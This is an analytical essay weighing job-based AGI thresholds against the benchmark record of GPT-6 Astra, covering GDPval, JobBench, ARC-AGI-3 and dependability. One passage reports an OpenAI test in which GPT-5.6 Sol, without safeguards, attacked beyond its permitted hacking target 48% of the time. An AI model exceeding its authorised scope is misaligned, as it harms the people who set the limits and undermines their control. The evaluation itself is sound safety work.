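In a note about the project, Imas says that it defines thresholds such as minimal AGI by how they transform the economy. The definitions compare abilities, but a coordination score of 1 does mark an economic change. Many firms compete below that score, while above it a few giant firms run mostly by AI can take over an industry, and people may lose their jobs suddenly when human firms can't keep up.

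None of these stages corresponds to a percentage of jobs. Supercooperative AI could transform an industry while some people were still better at some tasks, and supercompetent AI could outdo everyone at every task while firms remained limited in size. Lists of jobs don't include coordination either, although managers do a lot of it. An examiner who tested a system in one job after another, always as the only machine on the team, would learn very little about how a thousand copies would work together.

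AI agents have coordinated poorly so far. Imas and colleagues cite research in which teams of agents failed at between 41% and 87% of tasks because they misunderstood each other, lost information or didn't check their work properly. They think poor coordination helps explain why the economy has changed so little while AI has improved so much. That is plausible, but slow adoption would also explain it, and their model can't be used to determine which explanation is right. They call the model's outcomes scenarios, not forecasts, and admit that the formula for firm size in the example is a little "ad hoc". Imas expects the effects to appear in wages before employment or market structure.

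### Which jobs remain

The models give little support to an all-jobs threshold as a measure of economic effect. The last job is decisive for output only if it is essential and machines are abundant enough that this job limits output. The case for a partial threshold is somewhat better, since most of the change in output and wages can happen before machines can do every job. But the right percentage might be 50% in an economy with little capital and 91% in one with more, and it would change as people built more machines. Asking which jobs remain is more useful than using either threshold. A system that can do 95 of every 100 jobs has a very different effect if the other five are potter, novelist, waiter, opera singer and marriage counselor than if they include electrician and power-plant operator.

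Whether the remaining jobs hold back growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between what those jobs produce and everything else. Economists could estimate it by tracking how people's spending changes as automated goods get cheaper. If people initially spend half their money on human work and half on machine work, and the price of machine work falls by 90% relative to human work, the share going to human work should rise to about 76% if the elasticity is 0.5, stay at 50% if it is 1, and fall to about 9% if it is 2.

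Nobody can yet make this measurement in an economy where machines do 90% of the work. Korinek and Suh use 0.5 as a standard value, and Imas and colleagues use the same value for coding and writing in their example. An average from today's economy may be a poor guide to the last few jobs, because it mixes work people could easily do without, such as piano tuning, with work they couldn't, such as keeping the power on. The relevant estimate would cover only the jobs machines still can't do.

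## What present systems can do, judged by each threshold

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang went further three days later, writing on X that Astra had achieved AGI. Neither man said what a system must be able to do to count as AGI, so checking their claims requires choosing a threshold.

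### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman softened his claim when reporters pressed him. Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, and said he thought it did. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he also said that in a few years people might date the creation of AGI to "about this model". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, Astra or the next one.

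That uncertainty makes sense if Brockman had many people's thresholds in mind, since AI could meet a low threshold years before a high one. But it also makes his claim very hard to refute, because Astra could fail any particular test and he could still be right about the next model.

The Next Web (2026) points out that OpenAI's official account didn't use the term, and that Huang had sold OpenAI the chips. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company built the OpenAI campus in Abilene, Texas, and who had just called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang's commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but he offered no evidence beyond the model itself. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* had already mentioned in April 2026 that Huang had recently said AGI was here, so models much weaker than Astra had apparently met whatever threshold he had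 in mind.

Researchers who agree on what Astra can do also disagree about whether to call it AGI. Musser talked to several of them for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the early language models, because a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of things, however badly. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term, uses Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. He complains that it lacks a creative spark, so he is judging its depth, while Agüera y Arcas is judging breadth.

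In a report dated September 10, the AGI Society tried to make the claims testable by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, including Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, the robot student test and Nilsson's employment test. The Society says that no test of AGI is generally accepted and that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. For the imitation game, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

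Nilsson's test needs a count of the jobs a system can do. The Astra scores that the AGI Society reports are instead the shares of problems Astra solved in mathematics, programming, computer use and other areas. A score of 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems doesn't show whether Astra could work as a financial examiner.

The AGI Society also includes a test by Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about AI, and Miles Brundage. They chose ten very different tasks and said success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Even Marcus, who cited these criteria in his reply to Huang, doesn't require success at all ten.

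The AGI Society makes another point that bears on whether one system has to do everything. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had generated the proof, and Astra then helped formalize and verify it. The proof may count toward what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it isn't evidence of what Astra could have done alone.

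### Single pieces of work

The best-known test based on paid work is GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations. An AI system and a professional each do the same task, such as editing an article or revising a price quotation, and independent experts compare the results without knowing which is which.

Scores have risen quickly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, won or tied 13.7% of its comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. The Potomac Institute, a US think tank, put early results for the leading systems between 38% and 48%. The best scores had passed 70% by May 2026, when *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) called the test close to saturation.

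GDPval's headline score counts ties as successes, so a score of 70% doesn't necessarily mean that a system outperformed the professionals. Suppose the experts prefer the system's work in 30 of 100 comparisons, prefer the professional's in another 30, and can't choose in the other 40. The system then scores 70% although it only matched the professionals. That would be enough for a definition that requires a machine to match people, but OpenAI's charter requires it to outperform them. Someone applying the charter should therefore leave out the ties and compare wins with losses.

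OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has long tables of results but no score on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work. Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a software engineer, reports that the model's system card has none either, and calls the omission odd for a launch in which OpenAI welcomed the AGI era. The omission isn't evidence of a bad score, since OpenAI may have thought the test too easy to be informative. But OpenAI launched Astra without showing how it compares with professionals on that test.

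The nearest substitute comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models and has adapted OpenAI's tasks. It ranks models by Elo rating, as in chess. Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. If the ratings work as they do in chess, Astra's answer should beat Sol's about 44% of the time. Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for two of Anthropic's models, so it may have been stopping too soon. The ranking compares models only with each other, so it can't show whether Astra would pass the original test.

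Even a perfect GDPval score would leave most jobs untested. Its 44 occupations are about 5% of the roughly 830 in the official US list, and OpenAI didn't choose them at random. The tasks are also fairly self-contained. A reporter's task, for instance, is to edit one story from sources that someone has already gathered.

### Messier work

Li and colleagues built JobBench to be harder in this respect. They started from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like an AI to take over each of their duties, then wrote 130 tasks in 35 occupations from the duties workers most wanted to hand over. In a task from a reporter's job, the AI has to cross-check several years of water-quality data against official guidance, identify the readings that exceed the limits and the communities at risk, and assemble material for publication. Some of the files in these tasks contradict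 each other.

Tasks have an average of 35.6 yes-or-no criteria, which Li and colleagues group into chains that follow an expert's reasoning. An agent gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it, so a correct figure reached through a wrong inference gets no credit. Another AI model does the grading, and when Li and colleagues tried a stronger model as the judge, the scores differed by less than 1%.

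The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks. It did best in the arts group, at 64.2%, and worst in management, at 38.8%. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have released stronger models since, so 45.9% may understate what current systems can do. The score includes partial credit, so it doesn't measure the share of tasks the agent finished or the share of jobs it could do. An agent could earn half the credit on every task without completing any of them to a standard an employer would accept.

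Li and colleagues describe the Remote Labor Index as a measure of whole remote-work projects against what contractors earn for them. Completing such a project is closer to employment than editing one article, because the system has to turn a client's request into something the client would pay for. The projects can also be weighted by price, much like the jobs in Mann's money-weighted basket. However, a project ends when the client accepts it, whereas an employee has to deal with the later consequences of their work.

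Astra's own results come from tests of office work on a computer:

| Test | What the system has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks in real software | 53.6% | 59.3% | OpenAI |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks in ordinary computer programs, with partial credit | 65.7% | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% | OpenAI |
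| AutomationBench-AA | Another version of the same benchmark | 60% | 69% | Artificial Analysis |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning over professional documents, with every criterion met | 27% | 31% | Artificial Analysis |
| AA-Briefcase | Projects of several weeks, with thousands of files | Baseline | About 90 Elo points higher | Artificial Analysis |

Astra improves on Sol in every row, but by very different amounts. On AutomationBench, which the software company Zapier created, Astra more than doubles Sol's score in OpenAI's figures but gains only nine points in Artificial Analysis' version. Astra scores 41% in one version and 69% in the other. Neither score is a reliable measure of the share of business workflows that AI can do, because the results depend so much on how the tester sets up and grades the work.

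Computer use still matters for job coverage. Brockman told Stratechery that earlier systems could use a program only if somebody had written a connector for it, which ruled out much office software. A system that works with the screen, keyboard and mouse can at least attempt any job people do at a computer. Astra is also faster than Sol, taking about 40 minutes on an OSWorld task that took Sol about 75.

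### What a year in the job would add

All these tests leave out most of what happens after an employer hires somebody. A bookkeeper in her first year at a small firm, for example, learns that one customer always pays late but does pay, that the owner wants bad news by phone, and that last March's accounts contain an uncorrected error. When an invoice looks wrong, she asks the colleague who sent it. By December she is much better at the job than in January, although she may be no better at bookkeeping in general.

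A JobBench agent gets at most 60 minutes, sees only the files for one task and has nobody to ask. AA-Briefcase comes closest to a long assignment because its tasks build on each other, but it consists of project files and doesn't simulate an impatient owner. OpenAI acknowledged these limits when it published GDPval, and said it planned tests with more industries and more interaction. These tests can't show whether Astra would do badly or excel as a bookkeeper, but a trial of several months, like the one Mann proposed, could.

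### Learning an unfamiliar task

The argument for requiring every job depends on what a system can learn, and the evidence for Astra is stronger on that point. ARC-AGI-3 gives a system small game-like puzzles without instructions. The system has to work out by trial and error what its actions do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. People can solve these puzzles, but in April 2026 the best AI models scored below 1%, according to Semafor.

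Five months later Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The figures in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* show how much this matters when the model spends little effort on each step:

| Effort setting | Standard software | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
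| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard software, Astra in effect loses its train of thought after every move and has to reconstruct it from what it can currently see. More reasoning at each move makes up for some of this loss. With the adapter, Astra doesn't need to compensate, and the amount of reasoning hardly matters. At the maximum setting, the adapter also made the test about a third cheaper to run.

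Live Science reports that critics object to the higher score because rival developers can't use the adapter. That is a good reason to compare models by their standard scores, but a weaker reason to ignore the 99.9% score when judging what Astra can do, since an employer would use whatever set-up worked best. OpenAI says the changed settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

Astra was also efficient, needing fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But Chollet's definition counts a system's prior knowledge against it as well as its practice, and Astra began with far more training than any human player. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, makes a similar complaint in Musser's article. He thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have.

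Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI", and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. The puzzles are short, and each one behaves the same way every time. A small-engine repairer has to deal with worn parts, missing manuals and customers who describe the problem poorly, and the apprenticeship may last years. Astra's score makes it harder to argue that present systems can only reuse what they learned in training, but it doesn't establish that Astra could learn a trade.

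To learn on the job, a system must also remember what it learned. Astra does this mostly by writing notes. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, it can keep notes from one stretch of work to the next and search its earlier sessions, though OpenAI called the feature experimental at launch. Brockman doesn't think it matters whether a system stores memories in notes or by changing its weights. He says notes have worked far better than anyone would have expected two years ago.

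An employer would want to know whether the system is still improving after six months. Notes can record that the owner prefers phone calls, but they may be less useful for things people find hard to put into words, such as how a bolt feels just before it strips. Written guidance can also make a system perform worse. OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year writing instructions to show their models the right way to do things at the company, and Brockman says some of these now have that effect on Astra. He takes this as a sign that Astra finds better methods by itself. An employer might find that encouraging too, unless the old instructions were there for a reason Astra didn't know about.

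A useful study would give a system and a group of new employees the same job and the same corrections, then compare their error rates each month.

### Dependability

An employer also needs to know how often the work will be right. METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would take. Its best-known figure is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. METR also estimates the length for 80% success, which is shorter because systems fail more often at longer tasks.

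An employee who succeeds at only 50% or 80% of her assignments is not dependable. With ten assignments a week, she would fail at an average of five at the 50% rate and two at the 80% rate. If the assignments are independent, she would get through a week without a failure about once in 1,000 weeks at 50% and once in nine at 80%. At 99%, she would fail at least one assignment in about one week out of ten, which many employers would accept. A system can therefore look impressive for completing half of the tasks that take days and still be dependable only on much shorter ones.

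How much this matters depends on whether someone can catch the mistakes. On a test of taking apart compiled software to see how it works, Astra solved 88.0% of the problems on a single attempt and 99.2% within four, according to OpenAI. Nearly all its failures were therefore on problems it could sometimes solve. A programmer who can test each answer could let it try again, but a marriage counselor can't take back what she has already said to a couple.

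JobBench shows a similar gap. Li and colleagues pooled the runs of many different agents and found that 95.4% of the grading chains had been passed in at least one run, yet the best single agent scored 45.9% on the harder tasks. The pooled figure is high partly because they removed tasks on which the agents collectively scored below 90%. Success in at least one of dozens of attempts doesn't yet make a system reliable enough to do the work unsupervised.

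Dependability also includes recognizing what one doesn't know. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer. Astra's rate was 51%, much better than Sol's 92% but still poor for a nurse or a tax adviser.

OpenAI tested whether its models stay within their authority by giving them an impossible hacking task and checking whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. Sol, without the usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and it has since abandoned the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science.

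Safeguards can also reduce the number of jobs a product does. Writing working demonstrations of security flaws is a normal part of a security tester's job. The public version of Astra refuses to do this, although Astra without safeguards got a perfect score on one test of that skill. A capability-based threshold should count what the unrestricted model can do, but a firm trying to replace its security tester would care about the version it can buy.

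### Physical work

Astra's scores almost entirely measure work on a computer. The AGI Society lists separate lines of research on robots and on driverless cars, including comparisons of crash rates between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Driving is a job, so a definition that accepts a collection of systems could count it. But Waymo's software can't keep accounts and Astra doesn't drive Waymo's cars, so their results aren't evidence that one system can learn both jobs.

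Artificial Analysis has designed a test that would combine learning and physical work. It gives a language model control of a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. The model practices each task five times and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then has to do the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and other details. This is roughly the right form for a test of apprenticeship, though a simulation leaves out the dropped tools and worn-out joints that make real robots unreliable.

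Home health aides, retail salespeople, fast-food workers and hospital nurses together hold about 9% of all US jobs, according to official figures. A system that can't lift a patient, restock a shelf or clean a fryer can't do the whole of these jobs, even though some of the work isn't physical. Adding cleaners takes the total past 10%, without counting builders, mechanics, cooks or warehouse workers. Jobs that require physical work almost certainly also account for more than 10% of wages, because nursing, construction and repair work pay reasonably well, and more than 10% of occupations, because the official list contains so many trades.

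### The verdicts

Present systems therefore fall short of a 90% threshold, whichever weights someone uses and whether or not one system has to do all the work. They also fall short of the all-jobs threshold, if it means jobs that machines can do today. Until Astra has had a fair apprenticeship, nobody can rule out that it *could learn* every job, but that seems unlikely because it is unreliable at much office work that needs no robot.

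Astra also falls short of a threshold that requires every non-physical job but no physical ones. It fails at over 40% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam and at most of OpenAI's own set of data science tasks. These tests may be harder than an ordinary week at work, and OpenAI's tables include no human scores on the same tasks, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Still, it would be surprising if a system with these results could do every office job.

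A threshold of half is much harder to judge. If mainly physical jobs employ 45% of workers, a program without a robot has to do 91% of the other work to reach half. If they employ more than 50%, it can't reach half. Weighting by wages lowers the requirement, since office workers earn more on average. If physical jobs accounted for 35% of wages, the program would need to do 77% of the rest. Astra probably doesn't reach either figure, because it would have to do whole jobs for months at a time, not just score well on parts of them. But the published tests don't sample jobs at random or track a system through months of employment, so they can't settle whether it does.

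| Threshold | Verdict | Main reason | Evidence that would settle or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every job, as machines are now | Not met | Robots can't do many physical jobs, and Astra often fails at office tasks | Successful trials in the jobs where machines now fail |
| Every job, if a system could learn it | Undetermined, probably not met | ARC-AGI-3 shows fast learning, but only in short puzzles | Apprenticeships in randomly chosen jobs, with suitable robots and a limit on practice |
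| Every non-physical job | Not met | Astra fails too many professional tasks on a computer | Scores for human workers on the same tasks, and repeated trials in the weakest occupations |
| 90% of jobs | Not met | Jobs that include physical work make up more than 10% by any of the usual weights | Robots that can do care, cleaning, construction and repair work dependably |
| Half of jobs, weighted by workers | Undetermined, probably not met | The tests cover pieces of work, and many workers have physical jobs | Trials of several months in jobs drawn at random in proportion to employment |
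| Half of jobs, weighted by wages | Undetermined, probably not met | Office work counts for more, but the tests don't cover whole jobs | The same trials in proportion to pay, including jobs that depend on colleagues and clients |
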